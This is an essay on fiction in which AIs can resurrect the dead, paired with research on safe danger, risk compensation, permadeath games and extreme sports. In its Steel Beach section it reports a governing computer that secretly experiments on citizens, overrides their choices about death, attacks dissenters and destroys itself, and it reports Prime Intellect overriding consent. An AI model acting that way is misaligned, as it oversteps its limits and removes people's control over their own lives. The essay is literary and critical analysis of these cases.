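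According to *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a critic's review of the novel, the Mind could instantly move a rafter out of danger. If it didn't, she would wake up in a new body if she had a stored copy, but some people take part without one.

Giving up the copy alone makes little difference, because the Mind would still try to catch a rafter who fell in. Suppose a rafter with 300 years left to live has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in on each trip, and the Mind fails to catch one in every 1,000 people who fall. Without a copy, she loses an average of a little over two and a half hours of life per trip. If she also persuaded the Mind not to catch her, the average loss would be about 110 days. She can refuse the copy on her own, but she needs the Mind's cooperation to face much risk of permanent death.

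The Mind seems to cooperate, since people die on Masaq' even though it could apparently save them. The most likely reason is that it was made to. The reviewer says the whole purpose of Minds is to make the Culture's humans feel happy and fulfilled, and people who came for a dangerous river would hardly be fulfilled by one that couldn't hurt them. Prime Intellect, which has a duty to prevent harm, would have saved every rafter just before they died.

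Two visitors argue about all this as they tour the sights. Ziller is a composer living in exile from his species, the Chelgrians, and Kabe is an alien. They wonder whether a simulation would do as well, whether keeping a copy is cheating, and whether going without one is wasteful and childish. They have this conversation so often that the reviewer begins to wish Banks would get to the point.

Whether a copy is cheating depends on what the rafter claims. A rafter with a copy can truthfully say that she rafted down a river of lava, but she misleads people if she lets them believe that she risked her life. The charge that going without a copy is wasteful is harder to answer. A rafter without one goes down the same river on the same raft, and the people who love her may lose her forever. She could reply that knowing this changes the trip for her, but her friends might still ask why they should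 bear the loss for the sake of her trip.

The reviewer sees the sports as entertainment that adds some flavour and a hint of danger to comfortable lives, because the Culture can't give its citizens meaning. This plausibly explains why people go rafting, but not why anyone would go without a copy, since the rafters who keep one get the flavour too.

### Grief and the wish to die

Two characters in the same novel do want to die, and not for sport. One is Quilan, a Chelgrian soldier whose people lost five billion lives in a civil war that the Culture caused by meddling in their politics. Chelgrians can also back up someone's personality at death, and those judged worthy go to a heaven run by Chelgrians who have left the physical universe. Quilan's wife died in the war too suddenly for anyone to back her up.

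He wants the same oblivion for himself. Counsellors, religious advisers and senior officers argue with him about whether this is selfish or masochistic. He isn't bored with safety, and he doesn't think a life needs an end to be worth living. He would probably accept a place in heaven at once if she could have one too.

His superiors give him a mission that suits his mood. He is to destroy the Mind that runs Masaq', which would kill about a tenth of the people who live there. The deaths are meant as revenge, because the rulers of heaven won't admit the war dead until someone avenges them with an equal number of Culture deaths. The Mind detects the plot in advance, and it has also been planning its own death. It fought in a much older war, lost its twin there, and has never got over what it did. It has made sure that no human will die when it does, and it and Quilan cease to exist together.

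One of Quilan's companions struggles to understand why anything as intelligent as a Mind would want to destroy itself. In *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks*, the reviewer answers that the Minds carry out the interventions their citizens want, then have to live with the results, which they understand far better than any human could. That may be right, though the death of its twin and centuries of guilt about a war might be reason enough. The Mind chooses a permanent death for itself and takes care not to impose that choice on anyone else, whereas Quilan's plan would have forced death on a tenth of a world.

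### An AI that will not let people go

John Varley's *Steel Beach* (1992) takes place on the Moon, where people have lived since aliens drove humanity off Earth. A Central Computer runs the colony and acts as its government, its court and a friend to every citizen. Medicine can mend almost anything. According to a fan wiki review, Shifti's *Steel Beach (Book Review)*, even maiming wounds heal within hours if the injured person doesn't die at once and help is close by.

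Slash boxing, a mixture of boxing and knife fighting, is possible because the fighters can expect to recover from nearly any cut, though one of them does die in the novel. A death in this sport can be permanent even if nobody refuses restoration. Whether it is depends on how quickly the fighter dies and how far away the doctors are, which the people who stage a fight can control to some extent.

Hildy Johnson, who reports on the sport for a tabloid, starts the book as a man and spends most of it as a woman. She has tried several times to kill herself. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Steel Beach*, she doesn't know why, and the computer creates a series of artificial memories to explore the problem. The computer is also concerned for a selfish reason, because it thinks the depression of Hildy and many people like her is affecting it (Dauer, 2019, *Steel Beach by John Varley*). Hildy shocks it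 by suggesting that it may instead be infecting them.

If Hildy is right, the computer can't assume that anyone's wish to die is their own, since it may have caused the wish. Hildy's own statements are another reason for doubt. In a passage quoted in Keifus's blog post *Steel Beach, by John Varley* (2009), she says that she likes life, "not completely, but enough to want to live it." She also says that she is curious about tomorrow, even if it turns out much like yesterday, that she is afraid to die, and that she can't imagine killing herself. Her account isn't reliable, as she also reports a conversation about suicide with the slash boxer who died. But if the computer treated each attempt as her considered decision, it would have to ignore nearly everything she says on the subject.

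A player who wants to end a Death Contract early has given Prime Intellect two conflicting orders. Hildy's case is harder because her actions conflict with her words, and she can't explain why. Keeping her alive while she works it out seems reasonable, but the computer goes further. It secretly experiments on people and has been trying to clone the dead. By Keifus's account, it has also tried to transcribe a conscious person's memories, which the computer itself considers unethical. Reliable cloning would solve Hildy's problem only by undoing each suicide attempt. She might be just as miserable each time she woke up, and she would have no way to refuse being brought back.

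The colony's computer tries to make sure that no death is permanent, whatever the person wanted. The main resistance comes from the Heinleiners, who have learned to survive on the Moon's surface without spacesuits and who live with as few connections to the computer as they can, partly to hide from its experiments. They don't want to die, but they accept extra danger because they would rather look after themselves.

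Hildy joins the Heinleiners to give herself something more to live for. She has already tried a simpler life in a habitat that imitates old Texas, including its snakes and sunburn. By the end she has a child, has suffered a serious loss, and is waiting to leave with them on an expedition. Black Gate's *A Gender Fluid Future on the Moon* (2026) treats the whole novel as a rambling essay on why people shouldn't kill themselves, with Hildy as the laboratory rat. Some characters suggest that human beings need risk, but other people and a project seem to help Hildy, and a slash boxer can have plenty of risk without either.

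Eventually the computer breaks down. It sends a secret army against the Heinleiners, then destroys its own mind, leaving its automatic functions to keep the air and power going. Keifus sees this as a sacrifice that may make people realize how precarious their life on the Moon has always been, but that may also doom them all. The computer had refused to let individuals decide when to die, yet it chose its own death without a vote and made everyone on the Moon less safe. It may not have died completely, since it turns up again in later stories.

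### A duel with no resurrection

A person in these worlds can stay dead only if everyone who could bring her back chooses not to. Michael Moorcock takes this to a comic extreme in his stories about the last people on Earth, who can make almost anything they can think of and routinely resurrect each other. One of them, Jherek Carnelian, travels to Victorian London, where the authorities execute him, and he wakes up at home.

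Werther de Goethe, who calls himself the last Romantic, complains that nobody faces real danger. A friend who has broken one of Werther's creations makes up for it by tricking him into believing he has committed a terrible sin, and he kills himself to atone. According to *Tales From the End of Time*, a synopsis of the stories, the others resurrect him and congratulate him on an excellent drama. He thanks his friend, a little hesitantly. He seems to have meant his death seriously, but the others turned it into a performance by resurrecting him.

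Lord Shark the Unknown, in "White Stars" (1975), tries to prevent his own resurrection by setting terms before a duel. He is a recluse who wants only to stop existing, but his surroundings protect him from any harm, so he passes the time fencing with a robot that looks like him. The Duke of Queens sees them fencing and thinks duelling might become a fashion. He takes lessons from the robot and from O'Dwyer, a stranded soldier from the twenty-fourth century, then visits Lord Shark to set a date and make sure they will have an audience. Lord Shark insists that they fight to the death and that no one bring the loser back.

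The Duke and Lord Shark have agreed to the same terms for different reasons. The Duke wants novelty and would presumably like to win, while Lord Shark would apparently be content to lose. If Lord Shark won, he would still be alive and the Duke would have died permanently to follow a fashion, so the bargain is worse for the Duke than he seems to notice.

The Iron Orchid, another of the immortals, visits Lord Shark to talk him out of it. She objects that his death would be a waste, much as Ziller and Kabe wonder about rafters who leave their copies at home. Her objection doesn't persuade Lord Shark, because he wants to be rid of his life.

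Nobody dies in the duel, because O'Dwyer has arranged for Lord Shark and the robot to be exchanged. O'Dwyer's fellow soldiers take Lord Shark and the Iron Orchid hostage and demand a time machine. They accept an airship, believing it is one, and leave with what they suppose is the robot. The Duke then fights his duel and destroys the real robot. In the air, O'Dwyer talks to the supposed robot, who is Lord Shark. O'Dwyer arranged the exchange because he had grown fond of the Duke and wanted to save the Duke's life without dishonouring either man.

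EBSCO's *The Dancers at the End of Time Series by Michael Moorcock* calls the agreed stake the "real death" and credits the soldiers with saving both men. The soldiers were probably the people most likely to interfere, since they came from a time when men killed in fights stayed dead. But O'Dwyer overruled two adults who had agreed on the terms. His interference is easier to justify for the Duke, who may not have understood what he was risking, than for Lord Shark, who understood perfectly and had long wanted a real death.

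### Caroline and Lawrence on the empty Earth

The last chapter of Williams's novel leaves Caroline and Lawrence with no one to rescue them. After Prime Intellect fails to keep its doubts in balance, Caroline wakes in a grassy pit that was once the basement of her hospital. Lawrence is sitting under a tree about a kilometre away, staring at the shadows of the leaves. Both have adolescent bodies, and Caroline's tattoos are gone.

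Lawrence has noticed a faint arc of light where the sun passes the edge of a leaf. Light bends slightly around sharp edges, but Prime Intellect simulated this only when someone asked. He concludes that they are on the real Earth and can die. The arc is weaker evidence than he thinks, because somebody could have asked for it. But they live as if he is right, and in time they and several of their descendants die without coming back.

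Caroline, a champion death jockey, is overjoyed. She tells Lawrence that there will be "no more Death stunts" and that she wants this life to go on as long as possible. She still wants danger rather than comfort, though, and proposes walking to Arkansas, where she was born. Lawrence protests that it must be a thousand miles away, that they have no maps, and that they could die. She thinks they probably won't, and says that life goes stale without something to do.

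Her centuries of practice are useful now. She can light a fire with a stick and kill a rabbit with a thrown rock, while Lawrence doubts he would have lasted more than a few days alone. She makes their fish spears and water pouches. He values a needle and a few metres of thread more than he could have imagined.

She also says that she is happy because "there are no choices." Her new life differs in this way from Lawrence's Task, where the work was hard and the burns were real, but she had volunteered for all of it. She worries that the choices will return once they are settled, and that she will lose her concentration. Permanent death is only part of what she likes about her new life, since she would have been just as mortal with a warehouse full of tinned food, but probably much less content.

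Permanence matters to her most directly in her tattoos. Lawrence pricks a phoenix into her back with a bone needle, a few centimetres in an evening. She may never see it, because there are no mirrors. He works cautiously because he can't correct a mistake. Near the end of her life, she tells her daughter Nugget that she has worn many sets of tattoos, but these are the ones that matter because she will die with them.

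Her judgement of her old friends also changes. Lawrence asks whether she sometimes wishes Fred were there to do the tattoos. She answers that if she had found Fred or Palmer under that tree, she would have killed him before he thought of killing her. Fred was an acceptable companion only as long as Prime Intellect could undo anything he did. She says the love she felt in Cyberspace has nothing to do with what she now feels for Lawrence.

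The harm this causes becomes clear over the following decades. Caroline gives birth in the mouth of an old mine, and Lawrence realises that he can do very little if anything goes wrong. In forty-two years the family lights its funeral pyre four times, for a grandson who falls from a cliff, two people who die in hunting accidents and a woman who dies in childbirth. It doesn't hold the ceremony for stillborn babies, or for babies it leaves to die because it has no hope of keeping them alive.

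The fifth pyre is for Lawrence. Caroline had expected almost six centuries as the best of the death jockeys to prepare her for nearly anything, but she falls to her knees and wails, which none of her descendants has ever seen anyone do. She had experienced only her own deaths, which other people had always watched.

She also becomes mortal again under unusually good conditions. A simple reversal would have put her back in her hospital bed, old and dying, for a few more days or weeks of pain. Lawrence thinks Prime Intellect lost their bodies in the collapse and grew new ones from their DNA. If so, she owes seventy-three more years of life, most of them in good health, to the AI whose every gift she resented.

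### Who never agreed to it

Caroline wants the Change undone and argues for it. Lawrence's consent is doubtful. He helps her make Prime Intellect break down, but he weeps when he finds out where they are. The First Law compels the AI to act, and nobody asks the other fourteen trillion people for their consent.

Williams never says what became of everyone else living inside Prime Intellect. Lawrence can't bear to discuss it and sobs that he has killed them all. Caroline tells him to stop blaming himself, because their whole culture built Prime Intellect and somebody else would have made such a machine if he hadn't. This is a fair reply to his regret about creating it, but it doesn't address whether they had any right to destroy it with those people inside. When she tells Nugget the story seventy-three years later, she says that she and Lawrence killed the computer but doesn't mention the people.

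Moorcock's immortals do better in a similar crisis. Their universe is ending, and the cities that power their wonders are failing. Lord Jagged, who has learned how to recycle time, offers to seal everyone who wants to stay into a single week that will repeat long after the universe has gone. Jherek and Amelia Underwood, a Victorian who believes that existence without duty is useless, travel to the beginning of the next universe instead. They can start life again in an empty world without making the others give up their parties.

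Caroline's children never had such an offer. No child agrees to be born mortal, and ordinary parents can't change that, but Caroline can affect how her descendants die. She knows how to make a bow but keeps this from them and buries any arrowheads she finds, because she thinks someone would eventually shoot his brother. Without bows, hunters have to get close enough to an animal for it to fight back, and she expects some of them to die. She also smashes the old signs carved in stone before the children learn to read. The chapter includes the sexual abuse of a child in the family, which Caroline defends as necessary for the new community.

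Caroline has decided how much danger her family should face without telling them there was a choice, which is very much what she held against Prime Intellect. Her policy on weapons isn't obviously wrong, since a bow may well lead to murder, though people killed each other with spears too. Nugget spends most of her life trying to find out what she hasn't been told. She writes down her parents' strange words on birch bark and hides them, then learns that Caroline has known about the notes for more than fifty years. Caroline finally tells her about the World Before in exchange for help down the path to a hot spring near their village. She then tells Nugget the computer's name in return for a promise to have the notes burned.

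Lawrence never approved of withholding so much, though he went along with it. Caroline has doubts of her own by the end. She dies in the spring, after telling Nugget that it would be wrong to fight it. In her last minutes she thinks that she would rise from the water as a young girl again and go back to her people if she could, because there are so few of them and they need her.

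## Do real people treat safe danger as the characters do?

Caroline changes her mind about death because Williams decided that she would, so what she does isn't evidence of how often real people would do the same. He could have had her beg for Prime Intellect to return after a week on the empty Earth, and the story would have been just as possible.

### What an invented case can show

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that people who bring up *The Terminator* in a discussion of AI treat its events as if they had happened somewhere else. They don't believe the film, he says, but they ask whether the same things will happen here.

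Yudkowsky once caught himself doing this. Someone had cited the most advanced traveller in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, who isn't very powerful, as evidence that Vinge didn't expect links between brains and computers to make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the traveller had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional person. He could fairly say only that Vinge chose to write the character that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to his own forecast.

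A forecaster can estimate that perhaps one person in a million would take up dying as a sport, with a wide margin of error, but a novelist has to follow a particular person, and the rare one who would do it usually makes a better story. Gavin, a Goodreads reviewer of Williams's novel, complains that it dwells on extremes and leaves out how the trillions of other people live. Williams's own figures partly support him. About 300,000 people attempted Lawrence's Task in two centuries, or roughly one for every 40 million people now living in Cyberspace.

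A story can still show that a situation is conceivable, as Williams does with Caroline, who can't stay dead but still has a use for danger. It can also bring out what readers think about such a situation, however rare someone like her would be.

Neither author offers his story as a forecast. Iceman marked his story's eleventh anniversary with a post called *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), in which he describes it as a product of its time that did not predict how things turned out. When he wrote it, people speculated that an AI would think in symbols and try to maximise a single measure of value. His disclaimer is about machines, so he could still be right that a lonely young man would enjoy puzzles.

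In his essay on the singularity, Williams makes a claim about people when he says that Caroline and Lawrence find another day of life worth working for on the empty Earth simply because they can't be sure of getting it. His own experience is a small piece of evidence against this claim. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, he explains that he never finished the sequel because he had spent most of 2006 teaching himself to build with papercrete, a mixture of paper pulp and cement, and filling his garage with test samples. The work gave him a purpose, which his characters lack, and made it hard for him to see the world from their position. He found this purpose even though, apparently, nobody's life depended on the work.

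Readers' reactions are evidence, although nobody gathered them carefully. Gwern's *MLP* gives a typical response to *Friendship Is Optimal*: "I think MLP:FiO would be hell, but it's better than our world today." That reader belongs in both camps, so the even split between readers who see a utopia and those who see a dystopia is less clear than it sounds. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on how AI might go wrong, calls the story "quasi-utopian", while TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal* records that some fans had to be told it was meant as cosmic horror.

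Williams's readers disagree more about the heroine, Caroline, than about the book. About 6,000 people rated the novel on Goodreads, and 74 per cent gave it four or five stars out of five. One admirer concludes that life under even a benevolent AI would be meaningless. Another reviewer, Matheus, thinks most people in Cyberspace seem happy and that Caroline is the real villain because she destroys their world out of pride. These readers sought out a violent novel about AI and chose to rate it, so their views may not be common.

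Such judgements also depend on which life the reader is used to. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation and that they could now leave it. When he told them nothing about the life outside, roughly half preferred to stay. Most people asked about entering a simulation say they would refuse, so part of their reluctance may be a preference for the life they already have. A reader who calls Equestria a hell might judge it differently after living there as a pony for ten years.

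### Fear of a drop that isn't there

For more than twenty years, researchers have put people in headsets and shown them a virtual drop to test whether they feel fear when they know they are safe. Their situation is close to that of a player who knows that an AI will restore her.

Meehan, Insko and colleagues (2002), in *Physiological Measures of Presence in Stressful Virtual Environments*, sent volunteers from an ordinary virtual room into one where most of the floor was missing and the ground lay about six metres below. Although everyone knew the laboratory floor was still there, their hearts beat faster. The increase was greater when a real wooden ledge, about four centimetres high, let them feel the edge of the pit with their feet.

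Later experiments have mostly used a plank at the top of a virtual skyscraper. In *Walk the plank!*, 74 people took a virtual lift up to one, and also did a neutral version of the task. Their average fear rating was already 4.41 in the lift and 6.03 at the start of the plank, before they had taken a step, and it rose only to 6.47 at the far end. In the neutral version it stayed low throughout.

People also react physically to safe danger. In *The Effects of Virtual Height Exposure on Postural Control and Psychophysiological Stress*, 42 people stood on unstable ground while a virtual open platform rose as high as 40 metres. Their distress, heart rate and sweating all increased, most of all among those who already feared heights. Those people also stiffened, making fewer of the slow swaying movements that people normally use to balance and more quick, small ones, which is a poor way to stay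 upright.

In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler discusses visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who tremble even though they fully believe it will hold them. She calls this kind of automatic response an alief, and says that it can persist when a belief contradicts it. If Gendler is right, a death jockey's confidence in Prime Intellect would not stop her from being afraid of falling. The jockey also has more reason to be afraid than the volunteers, since her fall will really hurt.

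In *Causal Interactive Links Between Presence and Fear in Virtual Reality Height Exposure*, Gromer, Reinke and colleagues (2019) showed 49 people who feared heights either a detailed virtual scene or a crude one. The detailed scene didn't make them more afraid, but the height itself made the scene feel more real to them. In an earlier experiment, *Height Simulation in a Virtual Reality CAVE System*, Gromer, Madeira and colleagues (2018) added wind to a virtual height projected on the walls and floor around volunteers, and those who were anxious about heights became more frightened. So Timothy might have made his cave more frightening by adding a cold draught than by correcting the stalactites, at least for a visitor who wasn't already an expert.

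Heights are an easy case, however. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* uses a plank about eighty storeys up because fear of falling is nearly universal and doesn't have to be learned. Palmer's exhibition frightened people with a language they couldn't follow and strangers making plans. Fear of strangers depends on what a person believes about them, so believing they can do no lasting harm might weaken it much more than it weakens fear of heights. The plank walk also lasted only about three minutes on average, and none of the participants did it as a job.

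Fear fades with repetition, and therapists rely on this when they use virtual heights to treat phobias. *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* reports an experiment with fifteen rides to a virtual plank, matched to a real one that lay flat on the laboratory floor. Before each ride, volunteers rated their anxiety and excitement from 0 to 10. Growing risk-taking went together with a fading emotional response. This link doesn't prove that people took more risks because they felt less, but that explanation would fit Caroline, who finds a cutting thread dull and makes it fatal on purpose.

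Parachutists can die, so they help to show how much of Caroline's calm comes from practice rather than safety. In *Gradients of Physiological Arousal in Parachutists*, Walter Fenz and Seymour Epstein (1967) tracked the heart rates of novice and experienced jumpers from their arrival at the airfield until the jump. The novices' heart rates rose until they left the plane, while the experienced jumpers' peaked earlier and had fallen by then. Practice had reduced their fear at the critical moment, although the jump could still kill them. Caroline would probably have grown calmer in a mortal world too, if she could somehow have got enough practice.

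### A middling dose

Many people choose to be frightened even when they know they are safe. They pay to enter haunted houses, and horror's share of the film market has doubled since 1995, from 5 to 10 per cent, according to *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation of horror film scenes*. Psychologists call this mixture of fear and enjoyment recreational fear.

The best-known study of safe danger took place at a commercial haunted house in Denmark. For *Playing With Fear* (2020), Andersen, Schjoedt and colleagues fitted 110 visitors aged 12 to 57 with heart monitors, filmed them at the most frightening points and questioned them about their experience. Enjoyment rose with fear up to a point and then fell. It was also highest when small fluctuations in heart rate were at a moderate level, while larger fluctuations went with more fear.

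This result is plausible, but it comes from people who chose to visit a haunted house. Someone who dislikes any amount of fear would have stayed at home. The researchers also didn't control how frightened each person was, so too much fear may have spoiled the visit, or people who were having a bad time for some other reason may have remembered it as more frightening.

People also adjust how much fear they feel. Clasen, Andersen and Schjoedt (2019), in *Adrenaline Junkies and White-Knucklers*, asked 280 visitors whether they would try to feel as much fear as possible in the attraction or as little as possible. Some looked for every actor in the dark, and others looked at the floor or held on to a friend. The two groups went through the same rooms and felt different amounts of fear, but were about equally satisfied.

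Friends don't necessarily calm people in safe danger. *Pandora's Box* summarises a California Institute of Technology study in which 156 people, in small groups, spent half an hour going through seventeen rooms. They faced a mock suffocation, a speeding car and a firing squad while wristbands measured changes in their sweating. The more friends in a person's group, the higher that person's general level of arousal. Exhibitions in Cyberspace draw crowds, which may be part of the excitement, though the performer usually goes in alone.

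*(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films, describes an early experiment that varied how suspenseful programmes were and whether their endings resolved the danger. People liked the suspenseful ones best when the danger was resolved. A death jockey's match is also suspenseful, and the danger is always resolved because the AI undoes the death.

But fear can persist after a safe ending. The same review reports on 530 papers that students wrote over three years about being frightened by films. About 46 per cent described disturbed sleep afterwards and 75 per cent described anxiety. These figures are probably too high for horror films in general, because students asked to write about being frightened will pick an experience they remember. They still show that people can lose sleep over a film like *Jaws* even though they know it is fiction.

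The exhibitions are far more painful than anything in the Danish haunted house. The upside-down U, in which enjoyment peaks at moderate fear, suggests that few people would enjoy them. Most residents of a world like Cyberspace might be content with a haunted house. Caroline needs something more extreme to feel even moderate fear, since it took rabies to frighten her.

### Does protection make people take more risks?

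Economists have argued for fifty years about whether people take more risks when they are better protected. If they do, and the effect is large, an AI that restores everyone who dies should produce a lot of death jockeys.

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman made the classic argument that drivers with a better chance of surviving a crash drive faster or less carefully and accept more crashes. American law had recently required car makers to fit seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety devices, and engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without them. Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number predicted from earlier trends, and concluded that the laws had not reduced deaths overall. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and there were more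 accidents that killed no one.

Later work counts against the strong version of this claim. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) found that belts saved lives among people in cars, though fewer than the government had claimed, and found no significant increase in deaths among people outside them. Because American states passed their seat belt laws at different times, Cohen and Einav could look at states that didn't have one yet, whereas Peltzman had to guess what would have happened without the laws.

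In a laboratory experiment reported in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking in Adults*, Tim Gamble and Ian Walker (2016) told 80 people aged 17 to 56 that they were testing an eye-tracking device, which was fixed to a bicycle helmet for half of them and to a baseball cap for the rest. The volunteers then played a computer game in which each click inflated a balloon and earned a little more money, until they either banked the money or burst the balloon and lost it. Those in helmets took more risks, apparently because of the helmets, even though a helmet can't protect anyone from losing a computer game.

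Barbara Schmidt and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with a different gambling game while recording brain activity. In *Wearing a Bike Helmet Leads to Less Cognitive Control*, they report that people in helmets showed less of a brain signal associated with careful control but did not generally take more risks. The helmet group chose the riskier option about half the time, however risky the alternative was. The study wasn't an exact replication, so it doesn't refute the first experiment, but it makes the original finding look less dependable.

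Studies of actual cycling support Peltzman's side even less. *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmets make people take more risks, three were mixed, and the two that supported it came from the same research group. In several, cyclists with helmets rode more safely, though that may only be because cautious people buy helmets.

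Restoration protects people far more than a helmet does. For the climber with 40 years left, a stored copy made 30 days earlier reduces the loss from a death to 30 days, a factor of 487. To cancel that protection completely by taking more risk, as Peltzman thought drivers did, she would have to replace climbs that carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of death with ones that killed her nearly half the time. Doctorow's characters who die a couple of dozen times a year have gone some way in this direction. Real cyclists don't seem to take more risks when they wear helmets, but helmets give only slight protection and fail fairly often, and a crash still hurts. Pain would restrain the climber as well, unless the AI removed it.

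The climber also doesn't have to want the extra risk. Peltzman's driver speeds up to get home sooner and accepts the added danger. An immortal who can have anything delivered is in no hurry, but she might stop using ropes because they are heavy, and die more often without ever thinking of death as a sport.

### Choosing permadeath

Video games are the one place where real people can already count on death being undone. In most games, a character who dies reappears a moment later with little lost. Some players instead choose permadeath, a rule that makes a character's death permanent.

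In *DayZ*, a multiplayer game set after a zombie outbreak, a player may spend many hours gathering food, weapons and medicine. A stranger can then shoot the character dead, and the player starts again on a beach with almost nothing. *Death and Dying in DayZ* (Carter, Gibbs and Wadley, 2013) found that the threat of loss made players care more about their characters. It also made every meeting with a stranger tense, since the stranger might help or rob them. Players said this fear was part of what made the game worth playing.

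These accounts come from people who liked the game enough to keep playing, and the researchers couldn't remove permadeath to see whether the same players would enjoy *DayZ* without it. Hardcore modes come closer to a test because they add permadeath and change little else, so anyone who picks one could have played nearly the same game without it. *Diablo II* had such a mode in 2000, and in 2023 its publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, opened hardcore servers for *World of Warcraft Classic*, where raising one character to the highest level can take hundreds of hours.

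The choice proves that some people want a loss that nobody will reverse, but not that many do. Fashion also plays a part, because popular streamers lose characters in front of large audiences. The loss is also easier to accept because it is limited. Unlike Julius, who wakes from an old copy, a hardcore player keeps every memory and all the skill, and loses only the character and what it was carrying. Players who die on Blizzard's servers can even move the dead character to an ordinary server and keep playing it there, though it no longer counts as hardcore.

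Blizzard could restore any character, so the danger on those servers depended on its promise not to. It had told players that it would not bring characters back even if a lost connection killed them. In March 2025, attackers flooded the servers with traffic during a difficult raid by a well-known guild of streamers, and many of the guild's characters died. Blizzard then announced that it would revive characters killed by such attacks.

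The company had a sensible reason, since the attackers had hurt people who were playing by the rules. Some players still objected that ordinary people had lost characters to bad connections for years and got nothing. After that, anyone on a hardcore server knew that permanent death had at least one exception and that the company could add more. Prime Intellect's players are in a similar position, since the AI may also decide to break a contract.

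### People who could really die

Most players of hardcore games would be horrified by a sport that might kill them. People who do take up such sports often say they aren't looking for danger, which makes it hard to use them to explain Caroline.

Eric Brymer and Robert Schweitzer interviewed fifteen extreme athletes, ten men and five women, for work that includes *Extreme Sports Are Good for Your Health* (2013). They counted a sport as extreme if a badly handled mistake would most likely end in death. The participants included BASE jumpers, who parachute from cliffs and buildings, and people who climb without ropes. These athletes mostly rejected the idea that they took risks for their own sake. They had trained for years to reduce the danger, and turned back when conditions were bad. They felt fear, sometimes intensely, but valued it as useful information and as something they could learn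 to act with.

An interview can't settle whether the fifteen are right about their own motives. People who love a sport have good reason to describe it flatteringly, and the fifteen didn't include anyone killed by their own misjudgement. BASE jumping is certainly dangerous. Søreide, Ellingsen and Knutson (2007), in *How Dangerous Is BASE Jumping?*, counted nine deaths in 20,850 jumps from one Norwegian mountain, or one in about 2,300. For a jumper with 40 years left to live, that is an average loss of just over six days of life per jump. Someone can accept that risk without wanting it, much as a commuter accepts the risk of a crash.

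Motives also vary with the sport. *Great Expectations* (Barlow, Woodman and Hardy, 2013) introduced a questionnaire that separately measures people's wishes to feel intense sensation, to manage their emotions and to feel in control of their lives. Skydivers scored high on sensation, while mountaineers scored high only on the other two. Mountaineers spend weeks cold, bored and uncomfortable, so their sport would be a poor way to seek thrills.

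Caroline resembles the mountaineers more than the skydivers. She was helpless in the nursing home and then came under the care of an AI that changed her body without asking. By the time Timothy meets her, the sensations bore her. If she wants to feel in control of her life, it makes sense that a long voyage satisfies her better than another inventive death.

The sociologist Stephen Lyng reached a related conclusion after spending years among skydivers, partly as a jump pilot. In *Edgework* (1990), he described voluntary risk-taking as an attempt to get as close as possible to a boundary, such as that between life and death, without crossing it. His skydivers prized the ability to keep control in near-chaotic situations. They had little interest in gambling or fairground rides, where the outcome doesn't depend on the person. When another jumper died, they tended to conclude that he had lacked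 this ability, which protected their belief that they had it themselves. Lyng thought that people take such risks partly because ordinary work gives them so little chance to use skill and judgement.

In a 1991 reply to Lyng, Eleanor Miller objected that his account drew too heavily on white men with leisure and money. A poor woman who takes risks to support her family has no need to seek out danger. The objection limits the theory's reach, though everybody in Cyberspace has leisure.

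If Lyng is right, most of what death jockeys do isn't edgework. A skydiver who hits the ground has failed, whereas Caroline is supposed to die. Lawrence's Task is much closer to edgework, because dying in the sun ends the attempt and a competent person can avoid it. Restoration leaves Caroline's skill and control intact but lets her cross the boundary between life and death and come back. Lyng's skydivers can't say how much they would miss the risk of permanent death, because they have never been without it.

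If an interviewer asked a BASE jumper whether she would keep jumping if an AI were certain to restore her, she could only guess. She might expect to jump twice as often, then find after a month that she no longer wanted to. No volunteer in these studies has lived with guaranteed restoration for a day, let alone for centuries. Over that time, people's fear might disappear completely, or they might lose interest in danger long before then and take up something else, such as music.

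In the same essay, Williams argues that immortals who keep growing would eventually run out of room and need what he calls "managed un-growth", such as gradual forgetting or a periodic reset. He expects people to find any workable version unpleasant, but it might relieve their boredom. Therapists who treat phobias know that a fear they have reduced often returns after a long gap without practice. Caroline, who has died regularly since the Change, might have regained some of her fear if she had stopped for a century.

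## Must a danger be permanent to be worth facing?

Even if Caroline got some of her fear back by taking a century off, she would still know that Prime Intellect was going to restore her. Some philosophers have given reasons to think this knowledge would spoil the danger, however frightened she was. Others think people never needed the chance of permanent death to do something worthwhile.

### Courage without death

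Martha Nussbaum made the best-known argument for permanence in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), a study of Greek and Roman philosophy as a treatment for human misery. She develops a comparison by the Roman poet Lucretius between a life and a banquet, which has a shape in time and a proper end. What people value, she argues, depends on their lives having an end too. For courage, her reasoning comes to this:

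1. Courage is a way of acting and reacting in the face of death.
2. Beings who cannot die never face death.
3. So they cannot have courage, at least as we know it.

She treats other virtues similarly. Moderation means managing appetites that could make us ill and eventually kill us, and justice and generosity concern things people need to stay alive, such as food. Without such needs, she thinks, relationships would become optional and playful, like those of Homer's gods. The parties in Cyberspace fit that description.

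In *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, Fischer (1999) replies that the first premise is too narrow, because people can be brave when facing horrible pain, disfigurement, separation from those they love, or financial ruin. He adds light-heartedly that immortal philosophers would still have papers rejected, perhaps indefinitely many, and that a colleague might ask one of them how he had lived so long and published only once in a leading journal.

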